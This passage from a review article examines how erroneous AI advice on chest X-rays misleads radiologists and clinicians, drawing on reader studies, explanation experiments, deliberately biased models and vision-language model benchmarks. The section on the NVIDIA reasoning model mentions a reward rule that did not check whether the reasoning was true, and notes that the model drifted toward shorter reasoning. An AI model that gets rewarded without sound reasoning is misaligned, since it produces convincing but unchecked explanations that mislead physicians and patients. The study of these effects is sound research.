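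The Tang and colleagues abstract gives 81 films with nodules and 59 normal ones, while a conference poster, Tang's *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (2023), gives 81 negative and 59 positive. This unresolved discrepancy does not affect the AUCs, which do not depend on how many of the films show disease.

### Radiologists who use the AI too little

Wrong advice does harm only when readers follow it, and there is good evidence that radiologists follow AI less than they should. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both overreliance, which it calls automation bias, and algorithmic aversion.

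Ignoring a program is reasonable if most of its marks are false, but harder to justify if the program is more accurate than most of its users, as it was in a large experiment with professional radiologists.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that first appeared in July 2023. Most of the radiologists work for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave only a probability for each finding on a list and drew no boxes on the images.

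Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's history, and some with both. They gave their own probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The reference diagnosis was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with that panel, since no CT scan or biopsy confirmed the diagnosis. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity (a white patch where lung should look dark) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

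The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined the AI's and the radiologists' assessments perfectly would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy didn't improve and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form:

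log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(the reader's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that output for patients with the disease than for patients without it. A reader who weighed everything correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1, provided the AI's evidence was independent of the reader's own. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the correct weight and their own reading nearly full weight. Under two other versions of the model, which fitted the data worse, the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, between 0.25 and 0.53.

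For example, if a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease and the AI gives an output nine times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones, correct weighting would raise the radiologist's estimate to 69%. The estimated weights would raise it to only 34%.

A radiologist can underuse the AI and still be misled by its wrong advice. Among 100 patients like this one, about 69 have the disease and 31 do not. The radiologist's probability rises by 14 points for all 100, which is the right direction for 69 and the wrong one for 31. The average error falls by about 5 points, but giving the AI its full weight would have cut it by about 19, so the radiologist misses most of the benefit. The 31 healthy patients still get a worse reading than they would have without the AI, though not as bad as if the radiologist had given it full weight.

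If radiologists only underweighted the AI's advice, the average reader would still benefit from it, but in the experiment the average reader did no better. Agarwal's team therefore looks for another error, and the data favour a model in which radiologists treat the AI as an independent opinion, even though both look at the same film. If crossing ribs make a suspicious shadow, the radiologist may half believe in a nodule, and the AI may give it a probability of 40% because of the same shadow. The radiologist then takes the 40% as confirmation and so counts the shadow twice.

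Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. When it gave a middling probability, they did worse than without it, in both their probability estimates and their follow-up decisions. When the AI gave a probability of 20% to 60%, they raised their own estimates, whereas the model of a correct reader lowers them.

When the readings are split by what the model predicts, the gains in one group offset the losses in the other two. In about a quarter of the readings, the model predicts that the AI should help even a reader who counts shared evidence twice, and there the error fell by 9.5 points out of 100. The error rose by 3.2 points in the 52% of readings where the model makes no clear prediction, and by 4.2 points in the 22% where it predicts harm. The weighted average is a rise of 0.2 points, which is practically zero.

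Several other explanations for the missing benefit look weak. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the radiologists did about as well as those who had originally read the films at Stanford, so carelessness seems unlikely. Distrust of the tool also seems unlikely, since only 16% called it inaccurate in the closing survey. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero, whereas fear of lawsuits, which Bernstein's team suspected in its own readers, might make radiologists raise their estimates to match the AI's but never lower them.

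Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually have either the AI or a radiologist decide a case alone, and should seldom show the radiologist the AI's output. In their calculation for airspace opacity, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, humans should take part in 51% of cases and work without the AI in most of those. This conclusion depends on how the radiologists in the study behaved, and training that corrected how they weigh the AI's output against their own reading would change it. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist must report everything on the film.

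In the hospital survey quoted earlier, radiologists reported using the AI's results on 82.5% of the chest X-rays they read in a day. That figure doesn't measure how much the results influenced them, so it can't show whether they gave the AI the right weight.

### When the AI's probability was far off

Agarwal's main analysis groups the X-rays by the probability the AI gave, not by whether the AI was right. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a second analysis of data from the same project, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2024. It covered 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings, and grouped their judgments by the distance between the AI's probability and the panel's. It measured the AI's effect as the change in the distance between the radiologist's judgment and the panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100.

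| Distance of the AI from the panel | Effect of the AI on the radiologist's error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points larger (9.4 to 24.3) |

The comparison is close to the one that the invented radiologist called for. Other radiologists, or the same ones at another time, read films from the same pool without AI, so the difficulty of the films alone can't produce the losses in the table. But the bands contain different films. A film on which the AI is 80 points off is unusual, and radiologists may be easier to mislead on unusual films whatever the AI shows. The Harvard group acknowledges that it could not separate the effect of the AI's error from that of the patient's case. To separate them, it suggests giving radiologists artificially set probabilities,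 which is the planted-error method.

These radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the proper weight on average, but they still lost 17 points when it was badly wrong. An error of more than 80 points has a large effect even at a reduced weight.

Such errors were very rare. Of the roughly 215,000 judgments the 140 radiologists made, the AI was within 20 points of the panel in about 82% and more than 80 points off in only 371, or fewer than 1 in 500. Since each film got 44 readings on average, those 371 judgments may come from only eight or nine combinations of a film and a finding. The 17-point loss is therefore real for those films but weak evidence about others. Moderate errors, which were a hundred times as common, caused most of the damage. Averaged over all judgments, the AI's effect was under 0.1 points.

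The direction of the error mattered too. When the AI's probability was up to 60 points too low, radiologists' estimates were closer to the panel's than without the AI. When it was more than 20 points too high, they were further away. A likely reason is that most of the 15 findings are absent from most films, and radiologists reading alone may leave their sliders somewhat above zero, so a low number from the AI moves them in the right direction even when it is too low. False reassurance can still be harmful, because an average over 15 mostly absent findings is a poor measure of how often radiologists miss tumours. Bernstein's radiologists missed up to 33% of cancers that they had almost never missed alone.

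The AI's effect varied considerably among radiologists. The change in a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, compared with errors of 6 to 14 points without AI. For judging whether a film was abnormal at all, the change ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of radiologists did better with the AI on the two main categories. They also cite a 2026 replication in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI.

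The *Nature Medicine* analysis found no significant relation between radiologists' skill and the AI's effect on their reading when it measured the two on different sets of films. When it used the same films for both, a strong but false relation appeared, in which weaker readers seemed to gain the most from AI. The cause was reversion to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of films will probably do better on the next reading of them, with or without help, and so will appear to have gained from the AI.

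Part of the Agarwal paper has the same problem. It reports that AI helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident that a disease was absent, but it sorts them by the same readings it uses as the comparison. A radiologist who was confidently right by luck could hardly do better the next time. The split into three groups by the model's predictions has the same weakness, but the split by the AI's probability avoids it because the AI's output doesn't depend on a radiologist's luck.

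### Recent studies that split results by whether the AI was right

Published splits of this kind are still scarce for radiologists reading chest X-rays. The closest study in design is the Nottingham mammography experiment, in which ten readers used a commercial tool and their sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers it missed. Because real errors are rare, the researchers selected cases to include more of them. According to AuntMinnie, the 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, so it was wrong on 47% of the set. The errors were the tool's own, but far more common than in a clinic. Readers who noticed might have stopped trusting the tool, which would make the measured loss too small.

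The Seoul study of language models mentioned earlier covers chest images. RT Medical, a company blog, describes what appears to be the same study and adds that when the model's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was well written, readers who specialized in that kind of imaging resisted it, while the others went along with it. In the CheXpert result, by contrast, specializing in chest radiology made no detectable difference, but those radiologists saw only a probability, with no explanation to judge. The Seoul study had few readers and a mix of scan types, so it gives only weak support for a difference between specialists and others on chest films.

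## Wrong advice explained in words

The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment saw only a probability from the AI, and those in Rhode Island mostly saw a single word. Newer systems can give their reasons in a sentence or a full page. A bad reason might help a physician catch a mistake, but one that sounds good might persuade the physician to accept it. Sánchez thinks fluent text plausibly increases overreliance, but none of the studies in that review had tested this directly. An experiment by a team from Oxford, Vienna and London comes close by comparing one model's advice with and without written reasons.

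### A sentence, a heat map or both

For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania. They wanted people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, and screened applicants with a quiz on three films. Susanne Gaube, who led the 2021 label experiment, is a co-author.

Each participant read 80 films in about an hour, split into four blocks of 20. For each film, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". In one block the suggestions had no explanation, and in the other three they came with a heat map, a written explanation, or both. Participants believed that each block used a different AI, but one model had made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the films so that 70% of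 the suggestions were correct.

Each participant saw about six wrong suggestions per display, giving roughly 510 wrong-advice readings per display across the whole group. Every suggestion named an abnormality, so the wrong ones were all false positives, and the results don't apply to missed disease. Every block included AI advice, so the experiment can compare the displays but can't measure how much worse participants did than when reading unaided.

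| Advice | Written explanation compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Heat map and text together | 7.3 points less accurate |
| Wrong | Heat map alone | 6.2 points less accurate |
| Wrong, with a mostly accurate explanation | No explanation | 10.1 points more agreement with the AI |
| Correct, with a mostly inaccurate explanation | Heat map alone | 6.6 points more accurate |
| Correct, with a mostly inaccurate explanation | Heat map and text together | 5.7 points more accurate |

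Written explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, which lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong and raised it when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

A rough calculation shows how gains on correct advice can nearly offset a loss on wrong advice in average accuracy. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its advice came with text alone, and 63.8% of the time on average with the other displays, a difference of 3.5 points. If text raised agreement with wrong advice by 6 or 7 points, the 30% of films with wrong advice would account for about 2 of the 3.5 points. The rest must come from the other 70% of films, where people accepted correct advice about 2 points more often. That gain nearly cancels the loss on wrong advice. Text would give higher accuracy than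 the other displays only if more than about three-quarters of the advice were correct.

Kayser and colleagues calculated these differences from the accuracy that a mixed-effects model predicts for each situation, not from the raw share of correct answers. The model assumes that text has the same effect on every film, and only about 24 films came with wrong advice, so another 24 might give a different result. With 510 readings per display, the 7.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Some of the effects also lost significance when the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

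### How an accurate explanation supports a wrong diagnosis

Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggested diagnosis was correct, and separately rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to features on the film that would be relevant to that diagnosis, so an explanation could score highly even though the diagnosis was false.

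This happens because most signs on a chest X-ray fit several diseases. One of the study's example sentences is "Bibasilar opacities may represent atelectasis or pneumonia", meaning that white patches at the bottom of both lungs may be collapsed lung tissue or an infection. If the patient has collapsed lung tissue, a text can describe the patches correctly and still wrongly attribute them to pneumonia. A physician who checks that description against the film will find the patches where they were described.

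In the paper's example, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw an explanation agreed with the AI more often than those who saw the suggestion alone. Blood, fluid and infection in the air sacs all appear as white haze on a film, so a correct description of the haze does little to show which of them the patient has.

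The software's method makes such explanations likely. The model first predicts a diagnosis, then writes a sentence based on that diagnosis and the film. It learned to write from real radiology reports, so its sentences have a radiologist's vocabulary and tone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that this assertive, human-like style may be why people trusted the text too much.

When the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed lung and explained it poorly, participants did better than with the suggestion alone, because the explanation revealed the error. When it correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid inhaled into the lungs) and explained it poorly, they did worse. Participants were using the quality of the explanation to judge the diagnosis, which works only when better explanations come with more accurate diagnoses.

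When they did go together, text and heat map combined gave the best results, 7.1 points better than text alone and 4.5 points better than a heat map alone. These advantages survived correction for multiple comparisons. When they did not, people were more accurate with no explanation. Heat maps then lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combined display lowered it by 3.9, although the second drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Adding a heat map therefore reduced the harm from text but did not make well-explained mistakes safe.

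Such mistakes may also have been more common in the experiment than they would be in a hospital. The model's explanations usually contained much less correct information when its suggestions were wrong. But the researchers picked the 80 cases from a pool of 160 partly to spread the ratings evenly, which would favour unusual combinations such as a wrong suggestion with a largely correct explanation.

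Citations had a similar effect in a study of dermatologists, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 physicians answered questions alone, then looked at a language model's answer and the sources it cited. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who thought at least one citation supported the model's answer kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, while the others kept theirs in 23 of 25.

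The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so part of this difference may arise because physicians who already find a wrong answer convincing probably see more support for it in the sources. The instructions told participants to judge the citations separately from the answer, but that is hard to do. Still, the 57-point difference is large, and it matches the chest X-ray results, where a wrong answer was most persuasive when its evidence looked sound.

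### Readers preferred the text

After the four blocks, Kayser's team asked participants to rank the displays. On average, text alone ranked highest and heat maps alone ranked lowest, below even the suggestion with no explanation. Participants estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were the same model with the same accuracy. They also rated text highest on every quality in the survey.

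In ratings of individual cases, participants who correctly rejected a wrong suggestion tended to find the heat map more useful the worse it was. The team found no such relation for text. A reader can see at a glance that something has gone wrong when a colour patch covers an irrelevant part of the chest.

Participants also took longer with written explanations, spending 42.8 seconds on a film, compared with 39.6 with a heat map and 36.0 with no explanation. In Prinster's experiment, physicians who saw boxes agreed faster. In this study, participants agreed more often while taking more time, so slower reading doesn't guarantee that people are checking the advice. Participants also spent no longer on inaccurate explanations than on accurate ones.

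At the Royal Melbourne Hospital, radiologists preferred the fullest display even though they did best with plain text. That text only named the finding and didn't argue for it, so the two results don't conflict.

### What radiologists did with a language model's wrong answers

Written advice from a general language model can run to a couple of hundred words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of such advice on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed a free-text diagnosis for the same 20 patients, based on a short history and one or two scans per patient. All the scans were CT or MRI, so the results are evidence of how radiologists respond to written advice, and only indirectly of how they read chest X-rays.

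A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output that an early-2024 version of GPT-4 had written for the same cases, and the researchers left its mistakes in. One group saw a standard answer with a diagnosis and little or no reasoning, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the third saw a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis. The ranges in the last two rows of the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

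| | Standard answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases the model got right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 (top of list) | 16 of 20 |
| Change in accuracy from no AI, in points (95% interval) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a correct answer | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

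The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when the model was wrong. Radiologists who saw it gave the model's mistaken first choice in roughly three-quarters of those readings. In three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, but many radiologists still chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look like a complete set, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

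They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, which is true compared with the list but not compared with the standard answer. Radiologists followed wrong answers 30% of the time with the step-by-step argument, which was about 190 words long, and between 25% and 31% of the time with the standard answer, which was a third as long.

The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the standard group, mostly because of the model's correct answers. Its version of the model was right on one more case, and its radiologists followed correct answers more often. Those two differences account for at least 5 of the 7.2 points. When the team kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

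Each group's wrong answers also came from a different set of four to seven cases. If the list format's errors happened to fall on cases where the wrong diagnosis was especially plausible, the cases explain part of its bad result. The gap between 30% and three-quarters is probably too wide for the cases to explain all of it.

Explanations made wrong advice more persuasive in Kayser's study but made no difference in Spitzer's, possibly because the studies differed in their formats and readers. All three of Spitzer's formats were text, and even the standard answer averaged 63 words, so the study did not compare written advice with advice given without words. Spitzer's readers were practising radiologists, while most of Kayser's were students and non-specialists. Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul wrote that "expertise may serve as a safeguard against persuasive but incorrect rationales", as AuntMinnie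 reports. No study has yet shown both groups the same wrong explanation of a chest X-ray.

### A reasoning model and a questionnaire

Researchers at NVIDIA built a language model that writes out its reasoning about a chest X-ray region by region. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it to two radiologists, each with at least ten years of practice, who read ten films. The radiologists reported on each film without help, then saw the AI's list of abnormalities, and finally saw its full reasoning and a draft report.

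The paper's only evidence about wrong advice is one questionnaire item, "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions." Both radiologists mostly agreed or strongly agreed, and agreed more when they had seen the full reasoning. The paper treats this as a sign that transparency helps. But people who have accepted a wrong suggestion usually don't know it, so their own view is weak evidence of whether the AI misled them. Kayser's participants also thought most highly of the display that misled them. The reader test did not compare the radiologists' final reports with a reference diagnosis, which would have answered the question.

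The two radiologists finished abnormal cases in about 2.5 minutes with the full output, compared with 5.5 minutes unaided. They read each film unaided first and with the full output last, so some of the time saved came from having already read it twice.

The model's training gives some reason for caution about its explanations. The team began with about 100,000 hospital reports that another language model had rewritten in the style of a radiologist thinking aloud. In the final stage, a scoring rule rewarded the model for naming the right abnormalities, keeping to the format and writing at length, but did not check whether the reasoning was true. The team found that without a penalty for short answers, the model soon shortened its reasoning once it had the right list of abnormalities. Training like this can produce sound reasoning, but it can also produce a convincing explanation for a wrong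 finding.

### Editing a draft that contains errors

Some systems write the whole report and leave the radiologist to correct it. Any error the radiologist overlooks stays in the report, just as if they had accepted it. If the draft omits a finding, it has no incorrect sentence for the radiologist to notice.

The clean way to study this is to plant errors in draft reports and count how many remain after editing. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot of this kind. Three radiologists edited either a standard template or a simulated AI draft written by GPT-4, and the researchers put one to three errors into half the cases. With only three readers, one careless or very careful person could decide the result. No chest X-ray experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported how many errors remain after editing.

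EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a related study in which eight readers, half of them novices, reported on 35 bedside chest X-rays with and without a form prefilled by AI. Overall accuracy improved with the form, but that result doesn't show how readers did on the X-rays where the AI was wrong.

Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* covers a study of 756 chest X-rays, in which five radiologists worked from drafts by a research model. The share of drafts they approved without changes rose considerably during the study. Eun Kyoung Hong's team took this as a sign of growing confidence in the reports. The radiologists could have stopped making needless edits or stopped checking so closely, and the approval rate isn't enough to tell which.

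More is known about how well people find errors in a report when they are looking for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes an experiment with 200 radiology reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and the other radiologists found 80.0%. No AI had drafted these reports, and a reader can often spot a left-right mix-up from the wording alone but has to check the film to catch a false finding that is well written.

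The harm also depends on how many errors the AI drafts contain. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists reviewed reports by the model MAIRA-X and the original reports by the hospital's radiologists. They found an average of 0.06 critical errors per AI report and 0.03 per original report. Counting errors of every kind, the averages were 0.29 and 0.22.

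These numbers allow a rough estimate. If radiologists caught errors in MAIRA-X drafts as well as the proofreaders did, about one critical error per 100 reports would remain, fewer than in the radiologists' own reports. If they accepted half of the errors, as radiologists accepted half of the wrong suggestions in the 2021 label experiment, three per 100 would remain, the same as in their own reports. The actual rate could fall outside this range, because the estimate ignores new mistakes radiologists make while editing and because no one has measured how often they accept errors in drafts.

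Error counts are uncertain because radiologists disagree about what needs correcting. Three radiologists checked the MAIRA-X reports, and about 80% of the corrections they wanted to make to the AI's reports were each proposed by only one of them. They agreed even less often on what to correct in the original reports. The number of "surviving errors" would therefore depend heavily on who counted them, which is a good reason to plant errors that everyone can recognise.

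### How often current models are wrong, and what misleads them

Error rates vary widely with the model and the test. In a debate that RSNA covered in February 2026, one speaker said that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67% across models, and the rate of hallucination, in which the model reports something that isn't there, from 5% to 55%. AI reports can be nearly as accurate as human ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers noted missed findings in 18.5% of evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of evaluations of radiologists' reports. They noted false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively, though the count the review prints beside the 11.3% does not match it.

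AI systems do worse on direct questions. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems that anyone can download. They used 200 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer yes, so guessing would score 50%. The systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

Some of these systems barely used the film. The researchers asked the same question about another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was the opposite. One medical model answered yes to every question whatever the image showed. The three language models that did respond to the image still repeated about half of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong. The models' confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the part of the film that showed the disease, so a physician could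 not use it to tell whether a correct answer came from the film or from luck.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, set a harder task and added misleading information. They gave ten models 240 chest X-rays and asked each model to pick one answer from a list of 12. From the image alone, the models were right between 8.3% (the rate expected from guessing) and 35.8% of the time. The scores are low partly because the answers come from a standard list of labels, some of which overlap, such as "lung opacity" and "pneumonia", so a reasonable answer can count as wrong. The same models would probably score much higher on yes-or-no questions.

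The models scored differently when they also received a text. Sometimes the text was a preliminary note, like one a physician might write before the final report. A radiologist had prepared both accurate and misleading versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models.

| Model | X-ray alone | With accurate note | With misleading note | With misleading earlier report |
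|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 | 27.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 31.7 | 64.6 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 68.8 | 10.4 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 66.2 | 11.7 | 11.2 |

NV-Reason-CXR-3B, the NVIDIA model that the two radiologists tried, was the most accurate of the ten from the image alone and the least affected by the misleading note, though its score still fell by more than 15 points. Of these five, Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most from an accurate note. GPT-5.5 scored highest with the accurate note, but with a misleading one its score fell almost two-thirds below its image-only score.

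Lee, Kim and Choi also looked only at the films that a model had read correctly from the image. Misleading text made the models abandon 46% to 78% of these answers on average, depending on the kind of text. Misleading images, such as an arrow pointing at the wrong place or another patient's earlier X-ray, made them abandon 36% to 62%. Text and images differed more in how often a changed answer matched the suggested diagnosis, which happened 74.6% of the time after misleading text and 17.6% of the time after a misleading image.

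In a hospital, this could turn a physician's mistake into AI advice. An emergency physician might mistakenly write "pneumonia" in a preliminary note, and the software, which reads the note along with the film, might then report pneumonia with a fluent explanation. The physician, or the radiologist who reads the film the next morning, may take this report as a second opinion, though it largely repeats the first. The radiologists in Agarwal's study already treated the AI as more independent of their own reading than it was, and that AI had seen only the image.

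Withholding all notes from the software would prevent this, but it would also remove the benefit of accurate notes. GPT-5.5 answered 41.2% of the questions correctly when given an accurate report of the patient's previous X-ray, compared with 30.4% when given only the current X-ray.

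## Hospital and emergency physicians given mistaken AI

Besides the X-ray, hospital physicians usually have a patient's history, examination and blood tests, any of which could contradict a wrong reading by the AI. In an experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, a University of Michigan team gave clinicians this information along with an AI that the team had deliberately built to make mistakes.

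The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The last two groups train for less time than doctors and typically work under a doctor's supervision. All participants had to find the cause of acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. The AI covered three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each condition needs a different drug.

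### An AI that makes the same mistake every time

Each participant read nine vignettes, as The Hospitalist reports, and saw AI output on six of them. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registration entry, explains how the team built the errors. Three of the six vignettes came with an ordinary model. The other three came with one of these biased models, chosen at random for each participant:

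- one that always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
- one that always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older
- one that always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had put the film through a particular image filter

For the other two diseases, the biased model gave the same output as the ordinary one, so each participant saw one systematically unreliable score beside two normal ones.

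A consistent bias puts all of a model's errors on one group of patients, unlike the planted errors in the earlier experiments, and a model can be accurate on average while being useless for that group. The group can be an odd one. Under the filter rule, a hospital that applied the filter to every X-ray would get a COPD warning for every patient. Models learn such shortcuts from their training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that being female means a lower risk.

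According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Scores only | Scores with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The last figure comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a paper critical of such explanations. The difference between 11.3 and 9.1 could easily be chance. Each half of the sample made at most about 2,000 judgments with the biased AI (three vignettes with three diseases each), so the difference has a margin of error of at least 3 points.

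When clinicians saw only the model's scores, the biased model lowered their accuracy by about four times as much as the ordinary model raised it (11.3 versus 2.9 percentage points). A tool that worked normally for most patients and was biased for the rest would therefore do more harm than good once about one patient in five belonged to the affected group (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). A ward with many very old patients could easily exceed that share. All the built-in errors were false alarms, so the experiment did not test a model that consistently overlooks disease in some group.

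### What the heat maps showed

The false pneumonia scores came from a model that the team had trained to estimate a patient's age from the X-ray. The team presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. The ordinary model's heat map highlighted a cloudy area of lung, while the age model's highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, because bone density changes with age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

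The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. But to spot the age model's flaw, a clinician would have had to remember that the colours mark what influenced the score, notice that pneumonia doesn't show in the collar bones, and conclude that the score was worthless rather than that the map was a bit crude. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

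The bias was also believable, which may have mattered as much as the maps, though the study did not test this. An 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia, and an obese patient may well have heart failure, so a high score fits the history even when the X-ray doesn't support it.

### The model's own mistakes

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues then repeated the task without a built-in bias in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), which recruited 259 clinicians in nine states and used cases from 45 real patients. The model combined the X-ray with laboratory results, vital signs and demographics, and gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. It made 135 predictions, three per patient. The researchers separated out 28 predictions, of which 10% were right, compared with 91% of the other 107.

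Each clinician diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the 28 mostly wrong predictions and rose from 80% to 86% on the 107 mostly right ones.

Of the 33-point advice gap, 17 points reflect the difficulty of the cases and existed before anyone saw the AI's advice. The AI caused the other 16, through a loss of 10 points on one set of cases and a gain of 6 on the other. Weighted by the size of the two sets, the average gain is about 2.7 points, close to the 2.9 that the ordinary model produced in 2023.

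The wrong scores affected treatment too. Clinicians gave drugs to patients who did not need them in 55% of cases, compared with 40% unaided, and withheld needed drugs in 41% of cases, compared with 31%.

One possible remedy is to hide the wrong scores. For a random half of the participants, the researchers replaced the 28 wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message contained no opinion about the patient. Diagnostic accuracy returned to 62%, and unnecessary treatment to 41%. But they withheld needed drugs in 42% of cases, as often as the clinicians who had seen the wrong scores.

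Jabbour and colleagues suggest either that some clinicians took the message to mean the disease was absent, or that diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. The evidence is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis, the registered primary outcome. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not statistically significant. The test also favored hiding scores, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which ones to hide, whereas a working tool would have to guess.

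### Emergency departments with working software

Commercial chest X-ray software makes fewer mistakes than the Michigan model did on its worst predictions, and studies of the software in emergency departments mostly report average results.

Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, used software to read chest X-rays of patients lying down at the University of Tokyo Hospital. Very ill patients usually have to be X-rayed in this position, which makes a pneumothorax hard to see. The software found only 61% of the pneumothoraces confirmed by CT and raised a false alarm on 19 of 340 healthy sides of the chest, ten of them because of a skin fold.

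Three residents and three specialists in intensive care read the films, recorded an answer, and then read them again with the software's heat maps.

| | Residents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces found, without and with AI | 46.8% → 57.3% | 65.6% → 68.0% (not significant) |
| Healthy sides cleared, without and with AI | 96.7% → 96.2% (not significant) | 90.9% → 95.6% |

Residents improved mostly by finding more disease, and specialists by withdrawing false alarms. The software left more than a third of the pneumothoraces unmarked, so specialists who withdrew a diagnosis because no colour appeared could also have withdrawn correct ones. Their detection rate did not fall, so new detections at least offset any correct diagnoses lost this way.

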